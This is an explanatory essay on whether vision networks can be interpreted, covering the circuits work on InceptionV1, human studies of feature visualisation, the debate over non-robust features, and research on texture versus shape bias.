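Anyone might have guessed that InceptionV1 would detect curves, but the same layers also contain a family of neurons that nobody on the team had expected, which they named high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine, rapidly changing detail and the other side is smooth. They probably help find the edges of objects, since a photograph's background is often out of focus. The neurons puzzled the researchers at first but seemed simple once they worked out what the neurons detected. This family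 is a useful counterexample to the objection that people only find features they already have words for, because people don't usually describe images this way, yet one sentence can explain what triggers the neurons.

### Dog heads and jumbles of dog parts

Claims about what units detect are easier to doubt in later layers. InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. About a hundred of the network's labels are dog breeds, so a unit that only added up evidence of fur, eyes and snouts, wherever they appeared in the patch, would be useful in training. It would be a texture detector that happens to respond to dogs. The images that activate it most would still all show dog heads, so looking at them would not reveal that it was detecting texture.

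The weights suggest something more organised. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other. The pathways then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Units that respond to a head with a neck are excited only by a head on the correct side. The neurons that join the pathways respond to left-facing and right-facing heads over regions that extend in different directions from the centre, which allows the snouts to end up in the same place.

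A network that detected only a jumble of parts would not need to distinguish a head facing left from one facing right, because the arrangement of the parts would make no difference. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more elaborate solution of keeping the two apart when a cruder one was available. A car detector in a middle layer also depends on where the parts are, with wheels exciting it from the bottom of its receptive field and car windows from the top.

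The dog-head circuit had less evidence behind it than the curve detectors. Parts of heads also influence the later detectors through connections that bypass the two pathways. The team did not report how strong these connections are, so the later detectors may still respond to some jumbled head parts. They also had not yet tested their account by editing the weights, though they said they intended to.

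### Concessions and a fragile detector

The researchers also regarded polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to the whole programme. Even in the curve detectors, they did not understand the role of a long tail of smaller weights. Their evidence for universality was only anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained to recognise places rather than objects. But they pointed out that two features can be highly correlated and still differ in important ways, as with detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies.

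The detailed evidence also came from one network, and from photographs and clean drawings rather than adversarial images. This matters because Ilyas and colleagues had argued that people cannot see part of what drives a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs. The sceptics never claimed that the behaviour itself would look strange.

The drawn curves exposed a weakness of the kind the sceptics had in mind. Barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors fragile and non-robust, found the same problem as early as the second layer, and expected attacks on individual pixels to disturb them more. These neurons are therefore both readable and easy to disturb, which counts against the hope that readable features would be safe and against the argument that whatever an attacker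 exploits must be unreadable.

### What people can predict from pictures

The case so far rests largely on the judgement of people who had spent a very long time studying one network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with outsiders. Their motives included the sceptics' worry that the features a network is sensitive to might be imperceptible to people, and a suspicion that researchers publish only their prettiest visualisations. Participants saw images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and very weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

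Participants got 82% right when the examples were synthetic images from feature visualisation, compared with 50% for guessing. They got 92% right with ordinary photographs, and were faster and more confident. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had selected for clarity than on channels picked at random.

That is encouraging for the circuits side, since it means that people can predict something about typical channels, not only those chosen as good examples. It is less encouraging for feature visualisation, because the synthetic images helped people less than photographs did. In a second experiment under similar conditions, people shown the synthetic images chose correctly only 72% of the time. The task was also about as easy as it could be, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range.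 And people can choose correctly even if nobody can describe what activates the channel. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how they had done it.

Proponents of feature visualisation might answer that its advantage is causal. Dogs' eyes and dogs' faces usually appear together in photographs, but an image built from scratch can show which one activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered part of a photograph with a square, placing it where it lowered a unit's activation most in one copy and least in another, and asked people which copy activated the unit more. People chose correctly 60% of the time with no examples, 68% with feature visualisations, and 66% to 67% with photographs and other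 alternatives, so the visualisations helped a little, but only about as much as the alternatives.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest of these studies, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. When the examples were photographs, scores were around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. There was reason to expect scale to help, because bigger networks have more neurons and should have less need to pack several features into one, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

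Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task a little harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which is still far above the unit's usual activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell close to chance, so units that were easy to read at the extremes were not reliably easy to read at this lower level.

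These experiments count against the circuits researchers' impression that looking at the visualisations and some photographs is usually enough to grasp what a neuron mainly does. They are not evidence that the units are unreadable, because the participants had a few images and a few seconds, while the circuits researchers had the weights and several months. The experiments also score single units, so they would miss a readable feature spread over several neurons. But unless a unit has been studied as closely as the curve detectors, a label based on its top images is still a guess about the rest of its activation range.

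The visualisations themselves can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that somebody with access to a network can make its visualisations display something unrelated to what its units do, while barely changing its accuracy. Few networks will have been sabotaged in this way, so they also tested ordinary ones. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it ought to activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. For the most part, the synthetic images activated different units. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful, but they proved that nobody can guarantee its reliability without already knowing a lot about the network.

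This undermines the first of the seven lines of evidence for curve detectors but not the others. The hand-sorted images, the drawn curves and the rebuilt circuit do not depend on any synthetic image being trustworthy. Few other features have been examined as thoroughly, and the criticism is more serious for those supported only by a visualisation and a handful of photographs.

### The missing curve detectors

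When the circuits researchers plotted the responses of their ten curve neurons by orientation, they found a few gaps, two of them large. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly explained the gaps. If InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors that covers the full circle, it should also represent single curves at the missing orientations, even if no individual neuron does.

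Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the original team had catalogued. Some of the features learned from mixed3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations for which there was no neuron. One double-curve neuron broke down mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, which fits the suspicion.

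The method also split a second-layer neuron that the original team had been unable to classify into detectors for colour contrast, certain striped patterns and changes in brightness at various angles. So at least some neurons that had looked like counterexamples to the circuits view are mixtures of features that people can read.

This is about as close as the field came to a successful prediction, because the gaps were known before anyone had a tool for filling them. But Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count. The evidence for the new detectors is that they respond to the right images, and Gorton did not test whether later layers use them.

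### Circuits in newer networks

Most recent vision models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. Their individual neurons tend to be harder to read than those of older designs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such models and described some 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of one model, they found curve detectors that together cover all angles. In the circuit behind one of that model's curve features, colour contrast feeds line detectors, which feed curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1, though the two networks have little else in common. This is better evidence for universality than the 2020 anecdotes because it covers how the feature is built as well as what it responds to.

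Kim and colleagues also measured how much of a model's answer a circuit can account for. They kept a circuit $C$, set everything outside it to its typical value, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct class relative to its average score over all classes, $G$ is the complete set of features, and $\varnothing$ is the case in which nothing is kept. A circuit that reproduces the full score gets 100%. These are averages over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 images:

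| Type of circuit | Trained on labels | Trained without labels (DINOv2) | Trained on images with text (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Best circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Best circuit of autoencoder features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

A high score, like the one in the bottom row, doesn't mean that people can read the circuit. The circuit may include an error term, which stands for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture and has no description. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than the rest, and some, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, took real effort. A circuit can also give the right final score without matching the model's intermediate steps. When Kim and colleagues switched off the chosen features in one layer of the label-trained model, the activity of the chosen features in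 later layers fell by about 55% on average, compared with 36% for randomly chosen features.

A more convincing test used the circuit to change what the model does. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and a circuit for that class contained a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues found such accidental features in seven classes, using a single image for each, and switched them off. As they had predicted from reading the features, the model became better at telling images of the real object from images that contained only the accidental cue. Its score on that task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. A method that analysed each class's entire training set reached 0.917. Switching off the features changed the model's ordinary accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

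### How much of the work readable features do

The curve detectors refute the strong sceptical view that networks contain hardly anything readable beyond simple edges and textures. Anyone who still doubts them has to explain why a circuit built from their description behaves like the original, and why similar detectors exist in a transformer. The evidence is weaker for object detectors such as the one for dog heads, though their weights are hard to reconcile with the idea that they respond only to a jumble of parts.

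The work on InceptionV1 did not try to measure whether readable features matter less than the others. Automated methods can now find circuits that causally affect a model's output. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) extracted such circuits and edited them to make large pretrained models more resistant to adversarial attacks, so at least some attacks depend on circuits that researchers can locate. But researchers can locate a circuit without being able to read it, and a circuit traced for one class leaves out the competition between classes. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that circuits for different categories shared from under 1% to over 99% of their connections, and proposed that the full network needs inhibition to settle the conflicts between them.

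The sceptics could still be right about the many small weights. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, which has one reliable coordinate and 400 weak ones, the best rule for unaltered data gives the reliable coordinate about 15 times the weight of any other. Someone who looked only at the largest weight would describe the rule as a detector for the reliable coordinate, which would be accurate but incomplete. On a typical input, the weak coordinates together contribute 8 units of evidence (in log-odds), compared with 2.9 from the reliable one, and their contribution is the part an attacker can reverse. Nobody has shown that the small weights in InceptionV1 add up like this. But the circuits researchers mostly followed the main connections, on ordinary images, so their findings would look much the same if the small weights did add up this way.

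## What was predicted, by whom, and what would count as a hit or a miss

An experiment could settle whether the small weights in InceptionV1 add up to something important, but much of the dispute before 2020 was too vague to test. Someone who said networks "aren't interpretable" might have meant that they contain nothing readable, or only that unreadable features supply the last few points of accuracy. Later evidence may count against one of these claims and not the other, so it matters which one each person meant.

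### Strong versions and moderate ones

Most of the sceptical papers that Olah and colleagues cited were about what networks respond to, and their titles are modest. Jo and Bengio measured a "tendency" to learn surface regularities in their 2017 paper. The title of the best-known texture paper, from 2018, states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy, which implies that training can change texture bias. A preference for texture also doesn't make a network unreadable, because people can describe textures with ordinary words such as "fur" and "brick".

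Ilyas and colleagues went further by drawing conclusions about explanations. In a Reddit discussion with readers, first author Andrew Ilyas (posting as andrew_ilyas) said that non-robust features seem like a "fundamental barrier" to explanations of a model that are both accurate and meaningful to people. But he denied ever claiming that an ordinary network uses *only* non-robust features, and he doubted that anyone could show conclusively whether robust or non-robust features matter more.

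The strong version appears in the same thread, where another reader told a newcomer that, according to the paper, the important features are "too strange and statistical in nature to be explained in English". This has some basis, since the paper's abstract calls non-robust features incomprehensible. But the paper showed that people don't see these features, and it reported no failed attempt to describe them.

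The popular coverage was also mostly about how networks see, and none of the examples here predicts that explanations will fail. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a technical blog post, discussed images that looked like static to people but that a deep neural network (DNN) labelled as a lion with 99.99% confidence. It concluded that networks clearly don't interpret images as people do. Louise Matsakis covered the Ilyas paper for Wired on 8 May 2019 and wrote, as quoted by MIT News, that algorithms fooled by adversarial examples are "seeing something that people don't". A news digest linked to her article under the headline *Turns Out AI Machines Can Hallucinate* (ArtsJournal, 2019), followed by the question "Or Are They Seeing Things We Can't?"

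No named researcher seems to have said before 2020 that explaining neural networks was hopeless however people trained them. Mądry's slide comes closest, but it made an exception for intervention during training. The strong claim came mainly from unnamed people Olah and colleagues had talked to and from commenters like the one on Reddit. If it turns out to be wrong, that counts against a common belief rather than any particular scientist's record.

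### What people working on AI safety expected

Some of the clearest predictions came from optimists. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up Olah's opinions in November 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as people in every area). Olah thought that with enough work people could turn a whole network into understandable code faithful to the original, though the code might be as long as the Linux operating system's kernel.

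Olah also predicted how readability would change as models improved. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat better ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Stronger models have clearer concepts, and Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached about human level. After that, their concepts would still be crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger suspected that this final drop in readability depended on the reader being an unaided human, and that people with AI assistance might avoid it.

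In the comments under Hubinger's post, Olah called it a pretty accurate description of his views and explained that by "alien" abstractions he meant ones that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to understand. Expecting these is a much weaker prediction than expecting abstractions that people could never understand. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had independently made a similar guess. In *AN #80*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they adopted human concepts, and to find better, alien ones only later. He thought systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people could understand.

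Daniel Filan reviewed the post after the first circuits papers came out and was less convinced. He thought the evidence that better classifiers have more human concepts was weak, because nobody could say much about a concept without knowing how the network constructs it. He also pointed out that a system can use simple concepts that are still hard to recover. For example, neuroscientists struggle to find people's concepts in the brain's wiring, even though people understand those concepts easily.

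### The argument and its missing step

The sceptics argue that ordinary networks use features that people can't see in an image and therefore can't describe. They say these features affect the network's answers so much that an explanation without them is wrong about how the network works. They conclude that any explanation of an ordinary network will be either partly incomprehensible or unfaithful, and that the only remedy is to train networks that don't use such features.

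The relabelling experiments support the claim that networks use features nobody can see. Few people stated the claim that people can't describe what they can't see, and nobody argued for it. Another commenter in the Reddit thread, gwern, said that useful invisible signals shouldn't be too surprising, since software can measure a person's heart rate from ordinary video using pixel changes the eye can't see. But this signal also has a good description, "heart rate", which anyone can check by taking a pulse.

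A non-robust feature can also be easy for people to see. In andrew_ilyas's example, an attacker may replace an image's background. "Sky" is then a non-robust feature for telling planes from dogs, because the attacker can remove it, but everyone can see and name it. The argument works only if non-robust features remain hard to describe even after long study, and in 2019 nobody knew whether they would. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, had begun to visualise non-robust features in simple linear models, which Engstrom and colleagues welcomed as progress towards seeing what such features look like.

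An attack is also not enough to show that these features matter a great deal. Ilyas argued that they must be important because changing them changes the answer. A sceptical reader replied that an attack can exaggerate a feature's importance, giving the example of a weighted sum of 100 features, each with the same spread.

Suppose that ten of those features have a weight of 1 and the other 90 a weight of 0.1. If the features vary independently, the variance of the sum is

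$$10\times 1^2 + 90\times 0.1^2 = 10.9,$$

and the 90 small features account for 0.9 of it, or about 8%. An attacker who shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the sum by

$$(10\times 1 + 90\times 0.1)\,\epsilon = 19\,\epsilon,$$

and the small features now account for 9 parts in 19, or 47%. Features that matter little on ordinary inputs can supply almost half the force of an attack.

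The reader's example does not refute Ilyas and colleagues. If the small features all favour the correct label, as in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, they add up on ordinary inputs as well as under attack. An attack can't distinguish this case from one where the features add up only under attack. Removing the features and measuring how much performance drops, as the reader proposed, could distinguish them.

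Changing the training also helps only if the remaining features are readable. Adversarial training favours features that are stable under small perturbations, but a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts might be stable too.

### Four claims and their tests

The argument and the surrounding talk contain four claims that can be true or false separately.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
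|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** ordinary networks contain few or no readable features beyond simple edges and textures | People describe randomly chosen features, and apart from edges and textures the descriptions fail on new images | The descriptions hold up for a large share of features, including parts and objects, in several ordinary networks |
| **Importance:** unreadable features carry so much of a network's performance that readable explanations miss what matters | A network cut down to its readable features loses much of its accuracy or changes many answers, and further study doesn't close the gap | The cut-down network gives nearly the same answers as the original |
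| **Training:** a faithful readable explanation is possible only if the network is trained differently in the first place | Explanations keep failing on ordinary networks but succeed on networks trained differently | One ordinary network receives an explanation that is both faithful and readable |
| **Cue:** networks recognise objects by different visual cues from people, above all by texture | When texture and shape disagree, networks follow texture and people follow shape, even as networks improve | Networks follow the same cue as people and make similar mistakes |

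Since the curve detectors are readable, the existence claim now depends on the word "few", which is hard to test because researchers publish the features they managed to understand. A fair test has to pick features at random and count the ones they can't understand.

For the importance claim, Goh proposed a useful standard in a comment on Hubinger's post. An interpretable version of a network is faithful if it can replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. This is a high standard, and it came from an optimist, who said the team was not interested in approximations. But equal accuracy isn't enough, because two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of images if they make their mistakes on different ones. A good test therefore compares answers image by image. It also has to work on the original network, because retraining without the unreadable features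 would only show whether a network can do without them. It wouldn't measure how much the original uses them.

The importance claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because when a cut-down network does badly, the missing part may be unreadable or may just not have been read yet. The same is true of the training claim. A single success on an ordinary network would refute it, but repeated failures wouldn't confirm it, because a better method might still come along. (Using a sparse autoencoder doesn't count as training the network differently, since the original weights don't change.) Evidence that robust models are *easier* to read would fit the training claim without confirming it, because the claim is that ordinary networks can't be explained faithfully at all.

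The cue claim has the least to do with readability, although people often mentioned the two together, and one commenter on Reddit thought the focus on textures "very related" to imperceptible features. A network that identified every cat by its fur would be unlike a person but easy to explain, while one that used shape could still depend on thousands of tiny features that nobody could describe. Evidence for texture bias therefore doesn't by itself support the other three claims.

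### Where scoring runs out

None of the sceptics gave a probability or a date, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident. Ilyas and colleagues also limited their conclusion to models that use non-robust features. The optimists were hardly more precise. Olah expected concepts to start becoming alien at about human-level performance, but he didn't say on which task. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, belonged on the curve, he said he could offer only "wild speculation". A prediction that concepts will take more and more effort to understand is also hard to disprove, because it fits both a failure to understand a model and a success that took years of work.

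The word "readable" is harder to define. Olah and colleagues quote a 2019 interview in which Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to explain adversarial examples, said of interpretability, "I don't think we even have the right definitions." Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property people can articulate. The feature can be noisy or imperfect, but the glossary doesn't say how noisy. The two sides also didn't settle how long or difficult an explanation could be. Olah would have accepted one the length of an operating system's kernel. Ilyas and colleagues wanted explanations to be "human-meaningful" but set no limit on their length or difficulty. If a complete and accurate description of a network took a team ten years to read, Olah could call it a success, and a sceptic could reasonably say that no human understood the network.

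Finding even thousands of readable features also doesn't show that they are enough to explain a network's behaviour. A reader on Reddit asked Ilyas whether an explanation would still be worth having if it was unfaithful 10% of the time. It would be for someone who wants to know how a classifier usually recognises dogs, but if someone is checking whether a network will do something dangerous in rare circumstances, the 10% may include the only cases that matter.

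## Do networks and people use the same visual cues?

The cue claim is the easiest of the four to test because it concerns only the answers a network gives, not its internal workings. But an ordinary photograph can't show which cue a network uses. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that uses either one gives the right label.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

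Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built images in which shape and texture disagree. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same detectors at every position in an image.) They took 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, all from 16 everyday categories. They combined these by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the study had classified every source photograph correctly, so an inability to recognize the original object could not explain a wrong answer on a mixture.

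People saw each of the 1,280 mixtures for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral: choose the category you see, and guess if unsure. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither cue drop out of the formula, which becomes important later.

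People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. When shown a cat repainted with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. The other three networks also favoured texture, with shape biases of 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials, so the gap is not due to chance.

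The circuits researchers found curve and dog-head detectors in GoogLeNet. A network can evidently have shape features and still classify an image by its texture when shape and texture conflict.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust than the ordinary network to every kind of distortion they tried except blur. It also worked well on ordinary photographs, where its top five predictions included the correct label 82.6% of the time. The ordinary network scored only 16.4% on the repainted images by the same measure.

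### How far a network can get on small patches

The texture explanation would be hard to believe if nobody could classify ImageNet without shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that it is possible. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can see only small square patches. The network computes a list of features $h(x_p)$ for each patch $x_p$, weights them by $w_c$ to get the evidence for class $c$, and averages over all $P$ patches:

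$$\text{evidence}_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c\cdot h(x_p).$$

A BagNet averages across patches of an image, and the order of the patches doesn't affect the average, so it has no information about how the parts of an object fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from images of 224 by 224, its top five guesses still included the correct label 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet.

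The formula also shows exactly how much each patch contributed to an answer. Brendel and Bethge used this to find out which visual cues the network used. It recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch one hold it up for the camera. It treated typewriter keys as evidence of a handheld computer, and it identified grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck.

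Some ordinary networks behave rather like BagNets. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on normal images and 79.4% after an algorithm scrambled them into textures that people found much harder to recognise. Image parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted in VGG-16, though they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks. Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". This resembles the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which 400 weak coordinates outweigh one reliable one, but the BagNet experiments do not show that the regularities are invisible to people.

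### The part played by training images

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether convolutional networks are better at learning texture than shape. They trained networks from scratch on ambiguous images, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The cleanest test used a large letter made up of many copies of a small one, so that shape and texture differed only in scale. Networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

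So the cause probably lies in how people train networks on ImageNet. One possible cause was random cropping, a standard way of adding variety by training the network on a piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. Such a piece often cuts off the object's outline but leaves the fur. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They raised it to 62.2% without using any paintings by going back to random crops but making them much larger, and by training for longer on images with distorted colours, blur and added noise.

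As the network came to rely less on texture, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, while its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Texture is evidence about the label, so a network that uses it less does a little worse on images where texture is a reliable cue.

Hermann and colleagues also found that they could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. This complicates attempts to read a network, because a catalogue of its features would include shape features that have little influence on what it does.

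### Removing one cue at a time

The mixed images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but not how much it relies on either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three further objections to these images. The "texture" included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that seemed to follow texture may have been following those instead. Style transfer also painted the texture over the background, so it covered a larger area than the object's shape. And people answered by clicking on icons, which are small silhouettes and may have nudged them towards shape.

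*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) directly supports the objection about the background. It reports that shape bias rises when the texture around the object is masked out, even though the shape is unchanged.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results, and the people chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each achieved on the unaltered photographs.

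| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

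Comparing those two figures is risky, though, because the manipulations were not equally strong. On a sample of ImageNet photographs, the researchers found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing the rest of the texture might have reduced the network's performance a good deal more. The shuffle also creates sharp seams between pieces, which could reduce performance for reasons unrelated to shape.

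Comparing the network with people on the same images is safer. People lost about 2% of their accuracy when texture was reduced, while the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. When local shape was disrupted, the network's loss was about three times people's. By these figures, this older network depends on texture far more than people do, but it also depends more on every other cue in the table. This suggests that people are better able to use other cues when one is missing.

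The two ResNet-50s are perhaps the most useful comparison, because they have the same design and differ only in training. Modern training closed much of the gap, and CLIP closed nearly all of it. This may be partly because modern training often includes images with blocks cut out, which look a little like shuffled ones.

The cues a network uses also depend on the subject matter. Among networks with the same ResNet-50 design, those for satellite images depended heavily on texture, while those for medical images depended on colour. Fields and housing estates seen from above differ mainly in surface pattern, so a texture bias is sensible for that task.

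### When nobody can tell what the picture shows

Geirhos and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their mixed images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in people. (This is a different team from the one that traced circuits in vision transformers.) They asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in images sampled from the set, and calculated how well people agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people often disagreed about which texture an image showed.

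They also objected to the shape-bias formula, which ignores images where the network gets neither cue right. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network with 80% and 20%. A rising score may only mean that a network has become worse at textures. This is a practical concern, because even the most shape-biased network that Hermann and colleagues tested matched neither cue in 38% of the images.

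The formula's result also depends on which answers the networks can choose. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels, the networks matched the shape in 4% of mixed images on average and the texture in 21%. When the networks could choose only from the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from those averages, shape's share of the matches rises from 16% to 40%, even though the networks are the same.

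Kim and colleagues thought the suppression method of Burgert and colleagues was incomplete too, since it doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still expresses its results as ratios. Their own benchmark has 6,000 images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. They score each cue separately by where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all labels. If the correct label is in place $r_i$ for image $i$, the sensitivity to that cue is

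$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

so first place earns 1, second place a half and hundredth place a hundredth. Agreement among people was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures.

On this benchmark, a standard ResNet-50 used the two cues about equally, with texture making up 49% of its combined sensitivity. On the mixed images, its texture preference was 77%. Among networks with the same design but different training, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

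These results are also limited by the choice of categories. People recognise ten of them mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The benchmark therefore measures whether a network *can* use a cue where that cue is most informative, not which cue it relies on to classify a cat, which has plenty of both. Kim and colleagues also judged their benchmark partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from various kinds of training, which is a reasonable check but not an independent one. Their criticism of the older images is better supported than their replacement for the 22%.

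### Local shape as a win for either side

The term "local shape" seems to support the optimists, who had been told that networks see only texture, but it can also seem to restate the sceptics' original complaint. The papers that Olah and colleagues were answering had mentioned local structure along with texture, and a BagNet, the standard example of a network that ignores shape, uses image patches large enough to contain a beak or a finger.

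In a 224-pixel image, the pieces in the six-by-six shuffle are about 37 pixels wide. If a network used only patterns nine pixels across, about 61% of them would survive the shuffle intact, because a nine-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel piece in $29^2$ of the $37^2$ possible positions. Such a network might do better than the standard ResNet-50, which kept 28% of its accuracy, unless the seams between pieces caused most of the errors. Yet ResNet-50 kept 83% when the pieces were about 75 pixels wide. It seems to rely on structures some tens of pixels across, and much less on how larger pieces fit together.

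Structures of that size include eyes, ears and wheels, for which people have words. If they drive the network, researchers have a better chance of finding readable features, which fits what the circuits researchers found. The result is more mixed on whether networks and people use different cues. An older network relies on local detail much more than people do, so the sceptics were right that it recognises images differently, even if "texture" was a poor name for what it uses. But people lost only 3% of their accuracy when the large pieces changed places, so they too can recognise common objects in clear photographs without the whole outline.

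### The shape bias of newer networks

Most of the figures so far come from convolutional networks trained on about a million photographs. Larger models trained on more data score very differently on the same mixed images.

The highest scores come from image generators. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned models that generate pictures from text into classifiers. To classify an image with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to it and had the model remove the noise sixteen times, once for each category, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a cat". They took the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original image as the model's answer. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language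 model and answer questions about pictures. The table shows the results from both papers.

| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Imagen (generator) | 99% |
| People | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion (generator) | 93% |
| Parti (generator) | 92% |
| ViT-22B, a transformer trained on 4 billion images | 87% |
| CLIP, with one prompt per category | 80% |
| CLIP, averaging over 80 prompts | 57% |
| Vision-language models, choosing from a list | 53–74% |
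| ViT-L, a smaller transformer trained on ImageNet-21K | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% |

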